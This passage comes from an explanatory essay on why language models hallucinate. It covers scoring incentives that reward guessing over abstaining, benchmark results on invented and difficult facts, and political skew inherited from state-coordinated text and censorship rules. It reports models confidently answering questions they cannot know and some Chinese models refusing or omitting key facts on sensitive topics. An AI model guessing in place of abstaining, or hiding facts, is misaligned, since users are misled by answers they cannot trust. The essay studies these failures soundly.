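err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*ᶜ| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here sr is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by *N*, the number of training examples, and min|*E*ᶜ| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so that term subtracts only about half a percentage point. The term with *N* allows for chance and is large unless the corpus is enormous. With a million examples, it subtracts almost 12 points and cuts a minimum of 20% to less than 8%. With a billion, it subtracts half a point, leaving about 19%.

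The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on the observation that if a fact has no pattern and is absent from the corpus, training proceeds in exactly the same way whatever the fact is. The right answer can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random after training ended. No classifier can do better than chance on such answers, so it gets half of these test items wrong, and doubling that half gives the full share of missing facts.

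The supplement also proves that a calibrated model can come very close to this minimum. The model memorises every answer in the corpus. For any other question, it abstains as often as the source of the corpus does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding "I don't know" to a corpus therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns how often people abstain but still guesses the rest of the time.

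Country capitals appear often in a corpus, so their once-seen share is about zero, and so is the minimum error rate it implies. Models rarely get them wrong. By contrast, many birthdays appear only in a single obituary, and the minutes of a town meeting may be the only record of a decision. References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Authors list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in later papers, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The once-seen share therefore sets only a minimum, and a model's real error rate may be far higher. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between errors, once-seen facts and calibration.

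The result also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so every answer was equally likely beforehand. The dates of real bridges are less arbitrary. A model that favours the years between the wars will guess right more often than one time in a hundred, but its wrong guesses will be skewed towards those years.

### Clean text, calibration and many wrong answers

The general bound has three premises, and dropping each has a different effect.

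The proof assumes that the corpus contains no errors. Real corpora do contain them, such as the 1932 date in the council list. The proof doesn't apply to such corpora as it stands, but Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher there, because a model that fits false text also reproduces some of it. The assumption therefore makes their case harder to prove, and they use it to show that false text is not the only cause of hallucination.

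Calibration matters much more, as three models of the county's bridges illustrate:

| Model | errᵢᵢᵥ | δ | Minimum error rate from the bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned 80 dates and guesses the rest | 0.10 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.198 |
| Writes only the 80 sentences it has learned | 0.10 | 0.20 | below zero | 0 |
| Has learned nothing and treats all sentences alike | 0.50 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

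The model that writes only learned sentences never errs, and the bound permits this because δ is large. Pretraining works against such a model because one sentence in five in new text from the same source would be about a bridge to which it gives zero probability, and the penalty for a text with zero probability is infinite. More generally, pretraining tends to keep δ small for the same reason that it calibrates a model's confidence. A small δ doesn't require accuracy, since the model that has learned nothing has a δ of zero and is wrong 99% of the time.

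Calibration in this sense concerns the distribution of text, not the confidence of an assistant's answers. A model that answered "I don't know" for exactly the 20 missing bridges would be honest, but it would still have a large δ, because text from the corpus's source gives those dates rather than "I don't know".

The premise that wrong answers far outnumber right ones keeps |*V*|/|*E*| small. In a true-or-false question with no option to abstain, there is one of each. The ratio is then 1, and the bound shrinks to zero or less. For multiple-choice questions the researchers prove a separate result that needs no calibration:

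err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) · opt

*C* is the number of choices, and opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach. They apply the formula to trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", and again when the sentence begins with "He". Both predictions are based only on the words "out of", so the model must be wrong at least half the time. This error comes from the model's design, so more text would not fix it, even if the corpus contained thousands of examples of the correct pattern.

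### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no language model can be free of hallucination. One of their proofs uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's technique for comparing infinite sets. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the right answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on, which makes every model wrong about at least one question.

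Another proof concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure answers this correctly for all programs. If a model made only finitely many mistakes about it, a programmer could correct them with a table of right answers and have the procedure that Turing proved impossible. The model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. Mohsin and colleagues also point out that a model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of facts that have no pattern.

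Kalai and colleagues reply with a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator. It answers the questions it can look up or calculate and says "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, hallucination is unavoidable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

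Both sides can be right because they count abstentions differently. The diagonal proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The proof about halting allows the model to answer only yes or no. The proofs therefore show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that every model must state falsehoods. Mohsin and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that a model that refuses to answer such a question "reveals incompleteness", while one that attempts an answer hallucinates. The diagonal proof also uses a truth built to contradict the listed models, and there is no reason to think that the opening years of bridges follow such a rule.

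People also want a system that answers questions nobody anticipated, which the database and calculator can't do. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Abstaining also prevents errors only to the extent that a model can tell when it might be wrong. If a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and it answers only when at least 90% confident, up to 10% of its answers will still be wrong. It could avoid hallucination entirely only by abstaining whenever it had any doubt, which would leave unanswered some questions it would have got right.

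### How scoring rewards a guess

Post-training could teach models to abstain instead of guessing, and developers have already reduced hallucination a good deal by various methods. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucination largely to how the field scores its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best candidate for the bridge's date is 1932, with an 18% chance of being right, answering "1932" scores 0.18 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about the answer.

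Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains on the other 40 scores 60 and makes no errors. The model that guesses scores about 68 and ranks higher, despite making about 32 errors.

Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero, a guess with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*. This is above zero only if *q* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), so guessing is worthwhile above 50% with a penalty of one point, and above 90% with a penalty of nine points. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question itself.

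"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. The tests came from four leaderboards, which are public rankings of models, and covered subjects from graduate-level science to software repair. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help to solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know". Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct.

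Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while the main tests reward guessing over abstaining. They contrast hallucination with some chatbots' former habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one dedicated test can fix because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers scores on almost all of them. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

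Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how accuracy can hide the difference. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues recorded these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give GPT-5-mini a score of about −5 and o4-mini about −56, so both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

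When instructed that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its errors rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given without the instruction. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it could not answer, which means it had usable information about the limits of its knowledge.

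This comparison shows that scoring models by accuracy can favour the less reliable one. It doesn't show that this scoring made o4-mini guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. Developers can also resist the pressure to raise accuracy scores, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered the model's headline score. A direct test would train two copies of one model that differ only in whether the reward penalises wrong answers.

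### Microbes that do not exist

Questions about invented things separate guessing from faulty memory, because no corpus can contain the answer. Münch, Safaei and colleagues invented 200 names of bacteria for *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026). Fifty were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and fifty were mock Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*. The rest combined a real genus with an invented species, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*, or an invented genus with a real species name, as in *Temporibacter coli*.

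The researchers gave the names to 57 models released between 2023 and 2025. They asked each model to rate its knowledge of the species as limited, moderate or extensive, and told it to respond "NA" if the name wasn't a real or recognised species. Any rating other than "NA" counted as a hallucination. Across 11,399 responses, 33.6% were hallucinations, but the rate for individual models ran from 0.5% to 92%:

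| Model | Invented names it claimed to know |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 92% |

All 57 models were given names that their training could not have covered, and some almost always abstained, so guessing is unlikely to be a fixed property of language models. Size does not fully explain the differences between models, since GPT-5-nano, the smallest in its family, did better than GPT-5.

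Some models guessed even when they were allowed to abstain. Llama 3 8B Instruct misclassified 98% of the invented names with the shortest of three prompts, which lacked the explicit instruction about unrecognised names. It misclassified 97.5% with a longer prompt that included the instruction, and 74% with the longest, which also defined each level of knowledge by numbers of articles, genomes and cultures.

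The test defines hallucination broadly. Rating one's knowledge of *Solispira lumina* as "limited" counts as a hallucination because it accepts the false premise that the microbe exists, even if the model doesn't invent a shape or habitat for it. A low hallucination rate can also reflect general caution, since a model that answered "NA" to everything would score perfectly on the invented names but be useless to a microbiologist. On a separate set of real species, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 chose "NA" about twice as often as other models did.

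Ratings for real species also showed excess confidence. GPT-4o-mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 of 3,884 species, and GPT-4 did so for only 111. As an external check, Münch and colleagues compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each species. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, was 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.36 for GPT-4o-mini.

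### Knowledge and restraint in current models

A test of real but difficult facts can measure both what a model knows and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced such a test, which scores a wrong answer lower than declining to answer and includes only questions hard enough to challenge the leading models. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, evaluates models independently of their developers and found at the launch in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning that they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

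The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many right answers as wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on the net score, with 67. Together these figures imply that about 12% of its responses are wrong answers. That is more than half of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, so even the most accurate model still often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. Its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a model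 evidently doesn't need to know a lot to avoid guessing.

A user's risk depends on both accuracy and hallucination rate. Suppose one model answers 79% of a set of questions correctly and 12% wrongly. Another answers 40% correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, meaning that it answers 4% of the remaining questions wrongly, or about 2% of the total. A user who acts on every answer will encounter far fewer errors with the second model but will go without an answer much more often. The rates apply only to questions chosen for their difficulty and answered without search or other tools, so errors on everyday questions should be much rarer.

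Two models released in 2026 were more accurate than their predecessors but also guessed more often. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was seven points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, a record at the time, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net score did not change. One would expect this pattern if developers select models mainly for accuracy, but the figures don't show why these models answered more often. Both results come from the older version of the test. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's higher score is a real advance.

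Scoring has begun to change too. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall index of model intelligence, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience carries 10% of the weight and a low hallucination rate another 5%. For a model that answers half of the questions correctly and a quarter wrongly, and abstains on the rest, replacing one abstention with a guess would raise the index on average only if the guess had a better than two-in-three chance of being right. On HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions that carries a further 10%, only correct answers earn credit, so any guess is still better than none.

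## Distortions inherited from training text

If the training text contains nothing about a fact, a language model's answer can only be a guess. Text that covers a subject at length may still be lopsided, and a model that fits it well reproduces the imbalance. This can happen even if every page is accurate, because someone can repeat one account far more often than the others or stop the others from appearing.

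### Eighty copies and twenty witnesses

Suppose a council closes Pellow Mill Bridge for a month. The council says in a press release that the closure is for routine maintenance, and 80 local websites reprint the release. Twenty people each go to look at the bridge and publish a page reporting that the piers have cracked. All 100 pages enter the training corpus, which contains no other mention of the closure.

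Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to "maintenance", with the rest going to "cracks". The average training penalty over the 100 pages is

−0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*)

This loss is lowest, at 0.50, when *p* is 0.8. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the 80 to 20 split among the pages. Sampling then produces the maintenance explanation four times in five, and greedy decoding produces it every time.

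The 80 copies all go back to one press officer, so anyone weighing the evidence would count them as one witness against 20. Suppose the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, and each of these 21 witnesses is right only 55% of the time, independently of the others. The odds in favour of cracks are then (0.55/0.45)¹⁹, or about 45 to 1. If the council would have issued the same release whatever the state of the piers, its statement is not evidence for either explanation. But a model that gave "maintenance" a probability of 1/21, in line with the number of witnesses, would have an average penalty of 2.45, almost five times the minimum, so training would pull that probability back towards 0.8.

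Frequency is still often a good guide. Thousands of pages give the right year for the Golden Gate Bridge because many people could find it out independently. Frequency becomes misleading when copying is easy and one party does most of it, and censorship makes the problem worse. If the council has 15 of the 20 eyewitness reports taken down, the share of pages that blame maintenance rises from 80% to 94% without any new evidence about the piers.

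Removing duplicates from the corpus only partly helps. Software easily finds identical pages but can miss a press release that a website has shortened and given a headline. A model also learns more than how often each claim appears overall. If officials and residents write in different styles, a question in the residents' style may elicit the residents' answer. The language in which a question is asked can also affect which answer the model gives.

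### Scripted news in web text

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to examine whether government control of the media skews models in this way. Five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

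In their first study, they looked for it in CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scored the similarity between documents from 0 to 1, based on shared five-word sequences, and counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. Of about 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. The rate for football and the weather was close to the average.

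These copies remained in CulturaX even after deduplication. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the wording had evidently spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect it. State outlets also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or are suing AI companies over the use of their articles.

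Two research assistants checked a sample of the matches. In the band just above the cut-off, one judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, and the other 94.8%. But many of the web pages were composites with no central subject, and some shared only standard official phrases. A match therefore shows that a page shares wording with state-coordinated text, but not that it supports the government's position. The study also doesn't show what is in commercial developers' private corpora.

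The second study examined those corpora indirectly. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state-coordinated media. They gave the first half of each to five commercial models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations and checked whether the models closely reproduced the second half. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which was at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

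The models had probably seen the state phrases in training rather than guessed how to complete them, because the researchers estimated that these phrases were harder to predict than the comparison phrases. But a model can memorise a slogan without its other answers reflecting the slogan's outlook.

### Adding scripted news to a model

To find out whether such text changes answers, one would ideally train a large model twice, once with it and once without. That is too expensive, so for their third study Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 extra Chinese documents:

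- One version received scripted news.
- Another received news that was state-controlled but not scripted, similar in topic, year and length.
- The last received ordinary documents from CulturaX of similar length, without the state-coordinated material.

All versions then went through the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had no extra pretraining. After extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the Chinese government than that version's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so.

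When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web text both answered that it is. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. Its answers in other languages, including English, also shifted. Among these, the shift was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese.

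This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text, so it gives the best evidence of cause and effect. Comparing scripted with unscripted news also helps separate the effect of the government's wording from that of the subject matter. But the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The scripted articles were the last text the model was trained on before post-training, and recent text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens. The further tests in the paper's supplement include a repeat with Llama 3.1, but that is also a fairly small model.

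### The same question in Chinese and English

If models draw most heavily on text in the language of the question, state-coordinated media should affect answers in Chinese more than answers in English. In the fourth study, which tested this on commercial models, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the replies. Nine research assistants then compared each pair without knowing which reply was originally in Chinese. On questions about China, they chose the Chinese reply as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they chose it 52.8% of the time, no different from chance, so the Chinese replies were not more positive in general.

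With language models as judges, the researchers extended the comparison to further models:

| Model | Chinese reply more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each developer's pair, the larger model had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

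Such a gap has several possible causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to scripted news, and people who write in English may be unusually hostile to it. The Llama experiment suggests that both ordinary Chinese text and scripted news contribute, since both moved the model in the same direction. But the ordinary text comes from a web that censors have already removed material from, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the state's influence from everyone else's.

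The studies measure how much answers about China's political system differ with the language of the question, not how accurate each answer is, so a more favourable answer is not necessarily less accurate. If two answers contradict each other on a matter of fact, at least one must be wrong. If they differ only in emphasis, both may be true but selective, and a reader would need to check them against the available evidence to tell which leaves out more.

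### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media could plausibly dominate the text in it. This excludes languages such as English, Spanish and Arabic. Four models answered about 134 questions per country in both English and the national language. The less free a country's press was, according to Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index, the more favourable the national-language answers tended to be towards the country's leaders and institutions, compared with the English answers. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in both languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

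This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark or Norway in many other ways. For example, their languages may have less text on the web, and a model that writes a language poorly might give vaguer answers, which a judge could mistake for friendlier ones. To check for such general effects, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the trend did not appear. The original trend held when they compared against Spanish instead of English, and in three of the four models when they compared against Chinese.

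A free press could also skew a model's answers. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative stories, which might make answers in Danish too harsh on Danish politicians. Their study can show that answers vary with press freedom, but not which country's answers are closest to the facts.

The case for state influence therefore rests on how the six studies fit together. The text is in an open corpus, commercial models can reproduce it, training a model on it changes the model's answers, and the changes appear in the languages where we would expect them. Each finding can be explained without state influence, but a sceptic would need a different explanation for almost every study.

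### What newer models do

Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, describes a replication on models that were current in spring 2026. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. The 38 apparently include China, since the project's *Cross-National Audit* page plots it as a reference alongside the original 37 countries.

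*Model Audit*, another page of the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In a direct comparison, it was the most favourable model in both languages. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model has no skew or that it has the same skew in both languages.

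Newer models also completed more of the state-coordinated phrases than older ones. *Memorization Evidence* lists changes in method that may account for part of this rise. The new test counts a match anywhere in the reply instead of only at its start. The researchers applied this rule to old and new models alike, but the new models could write replies up to four times as long, which left more room for a match. The new models were also told to continue the text without comment.

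Developers test their models for political slant. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own evaluation of political even-handedness. Such a test can detect differences in slant between languages only if developers ask the model the same questions in more than one language.

### Skew without a censor

A corpus can lean politically without government influence. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the English training text of three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining text and by a factor of more than six in Olmo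 3's example answers for post-training.

The researchers then compared the positions in the text with those in the models' output on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. The average correlation was 0.88, and for Olmo 3 it was already above 0.9 before post-training. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear that models' political positions come from their training text, because the pretraining corpora also resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's positions would therefore have matched a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their result is an association and does not establish that changing the text would change the model.

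There may be no factually wrong answer to whether childcare should be free. Ceron and colleagues did not test whether the lean in the training text also pushes answers to factual questions, such as how free childcare affects employment, away from the evidence.

### Rules that act on the model

A government can also shape the model itself by regulating the company that makes it. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require such services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator.

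Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the topics from events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The results for questions in Chinese were as follows:

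| Model | Refused to answer |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–2.8% |

Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than a refusal. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another explained internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts entirely, compared with 6–10% for the American models. BaiChuan often refused to answer, but only about 8% of the answers it gave missed the key facts entirely.

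These differences could come from the training text, since Chinese models presumably read more of the censored Chinese web. Pan and Xu therefore compared languages within each model. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if the text mattered, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The two groups of models differed much less on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that neither a general lack of skill nor a different market is the main cause.

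Comparing languages is an imperfect test, because a model trained mostly on censored text might lack the same facts in English. But a model that lacks facts usually guesses. Polite refusals on sensitive topics and normal answers on others suggest post-training or a filter. The invented biography of Liu Xiaobo could come from gaps in the training text or from these later controls. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least, although its academic background may explain that. Pan and Xu stress that they observed models at particular moments and did not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

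Users are more likely to notice a refusal than an inherited skew. Someone who asks about a dissident and gets an apology knows that something is missing, though not always why. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu could only suggest that nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong had triggered a filter. But an answer that echoes scripted news reads like any other, and nothing in it shows where the wording came from.

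### Where the developer is based

Regulation, training text and the tastes of a company's staff vary with the country where a model is made. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, measured their combined effect. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They then had each model rate, in a new conversation and on a five-point scale, how positively each of its own descriptions portrayed the person.

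The ratings varied with the language of the question and the developer's region. Questions in Chinese produced more favorable descriptions of people known for supporting China, and questions in Russian produced descriptions more critical of the West. Models from Western companies were especially positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models also differed clearly from one another.

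Buyl and colleagues found it hard to separate the causes of disagreement between models. A Russian company is likely to train on more Russian text, support fewer languages and follow Russian law. Their method also gives the same score to a model that writes a neutral portrait but rates it generously as to one that writes a flattering portrait. They deliberately named no neutral position, so their results show that models disagree about political figures but not which models are biased.

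*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025) tested four models in March 2025. GPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral rated six world leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Xi Jinping was also rated negatively, except by DeepSeek, which was favourable to him on most topics.

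DeepSeek rated Xi more favourably than other models did, but it did not favour him over other leaders. It consistently rated Macron above Xi, put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings among the places tested. Mistral rated Macron no higher than its foreign rivals did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very positively while Elon Musk, who runs the company behind it, was publicly criticising him. National loyalty explains little of this pattern, and the large body of English-language text that the models share explains more. Consistent with this, DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher when the questions were in Chinese.

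DeepSeek's written reasoning also pointed to deliberate rules. Before rating Xi, the model produced text about a "highly sensitive topic" and the need to avoid comment on his domestic policies, which is hard to explain by the balance of news coverage in its training text. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news to DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3-mini in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. It also found that both the model and the language affected the answers.

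Chang and colleagues then tested whether favouring a leader leads to false statements. They instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold an opinion of a leader and asked how much the models agreed with debunked claims. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as that Putin rides bears. The assigned opinion had a weaker and less consistent effect on agreement with unflattering falsehoods. Because the researchers supplied the opinion, the experiment shows that models keep to an assigned role, but not whether a model's own mild preference would have the same effect.

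Two other tests compare answers with an outside standard. Loaiza (2025) had six models rate press freedom around the world and compared their ratings with a human benchmark. The models generally rated countries too low, especially those with the freest press, but five of the six rated their home country higher than this pattern would predict. A model can show this home bias and still underrate its own country. For example, a model that rates most countries 20 points too low and its own five points too low has a home bias of 15 points.

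The other test checked models' answers against the facts. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, the rating company NewsGuard gave five Chinese models ten false claims from state-affiliated media, and the models repeated or failed to correct them 60% of the time. The sample was small, and all ten claims suited the Chinese government. The result alone can't distinguish a political slant from a general tendency to accept false claims, which would have produced an equally bad score.

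### Knowledge that never reached the corpus

Missing information in a corpus can mislead a model, just as copied text can. Suppose that before Pellow Mill Bridge opened, farming families crossed the river at a ford upstream and passed on its location only by word of mouth. A model asked how people used to cross might describe a ferry, because riverside villages in its corpus often had one.

Some gaps in training text are deliberate. In a summary of their research, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues point out that when a country bans criticism of its government, the training text in its language may be less critical of that government. Pan and Xu add that decades of censorship have left certain events, such as protests, largely absent from Chinese text. Most gaps have more ordinary causes. Communities may have few computers, archives may never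 have scanned their holdings, and some knowledge is passed on through practice or speech rather than writing.

Critics call the outcome epistemic injustice, a term the philosopher Miranda Fricker made standard for wrongs done to people as knowers. For example, a listener may give someone's word too little credit out of prejudice. People may also lack the shared concepts to make sense of what happens to them, because those who shaped the concepts never had to deal with it.

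Tali Otmani (2026) argues in *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur* that generative AI marginalises minority knowledge in universities. Training corpora are mostly English and Western, she says, so they under-represent work in other languages or from other traditions of thought. A system that favours probable text will then leave this work out, without any institution having to reject it. Her main case is disabled people, who in her account are disadvantaged twice, because AI systems describe them through stereotypes and designers rarely consider them as users.

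The charge combines claims about the training text, the models' answers and justice, and the evidence for them is uneven. The imbalance in the text is easy to document. Chang and colleagues cite figures that put English at 46% of the documents in a Common Crawl collection and every other language below 6%. For their audit of press freedom, Waight and colleagues began with the 160 languages that a detection program had found in Common Crawl, out of about 7,000 spoken worldwide. They then dropped the languages that commercial models write too poorly to study, so even this broad test excluded the speakers most likely to have grounds for complaint.

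It is less clear how far gaps in the text become gaps in the answers. Pan and Xu's results contain a partial counterexample. Censors had suppressed many of their topics in Chinese, but American models seldom refused to answer in Chinese and missed the key facts in no more than a tenth of their answers. Exiles, foreign reporters and human rights groups had written about the same events in other languages, and their text had evidently filled the gap. The ford at Pellow Mill has no such second record. In cases like this, the theory of facts that appear once in a corpus predicts that models will guess. Tali Otmani argues from existing literature and doesn't measure this. The nearest experiment Otmani cites involved an image generator, which left out or marginalised non-Western traditions when asked to depict ideas from anthropology.

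A shortage of text can make a model easier for a state to influence, as well as causing omissions. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence on a model when it publishes a great deal in consistent wording, in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. A small test using the official vaccination schedules of more than 59 countries supported the idea that institutions other than state media can have this influence. The scarcity that helps a health ministry influence a model would also help a propaganda office, and speakers of a less-used language have fewer independent pages against which to check the claims of either.

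Whether an omission is an injustice depends on why the text is missing. A censor who deletes reports of a protest wrongs the people who wrote them, and so does an archivist who discards a community's records out of contempt. But a community that keeps its ceremonies private has chosen to leave them out, and including them without permission might be a greater wrong than omitting them.

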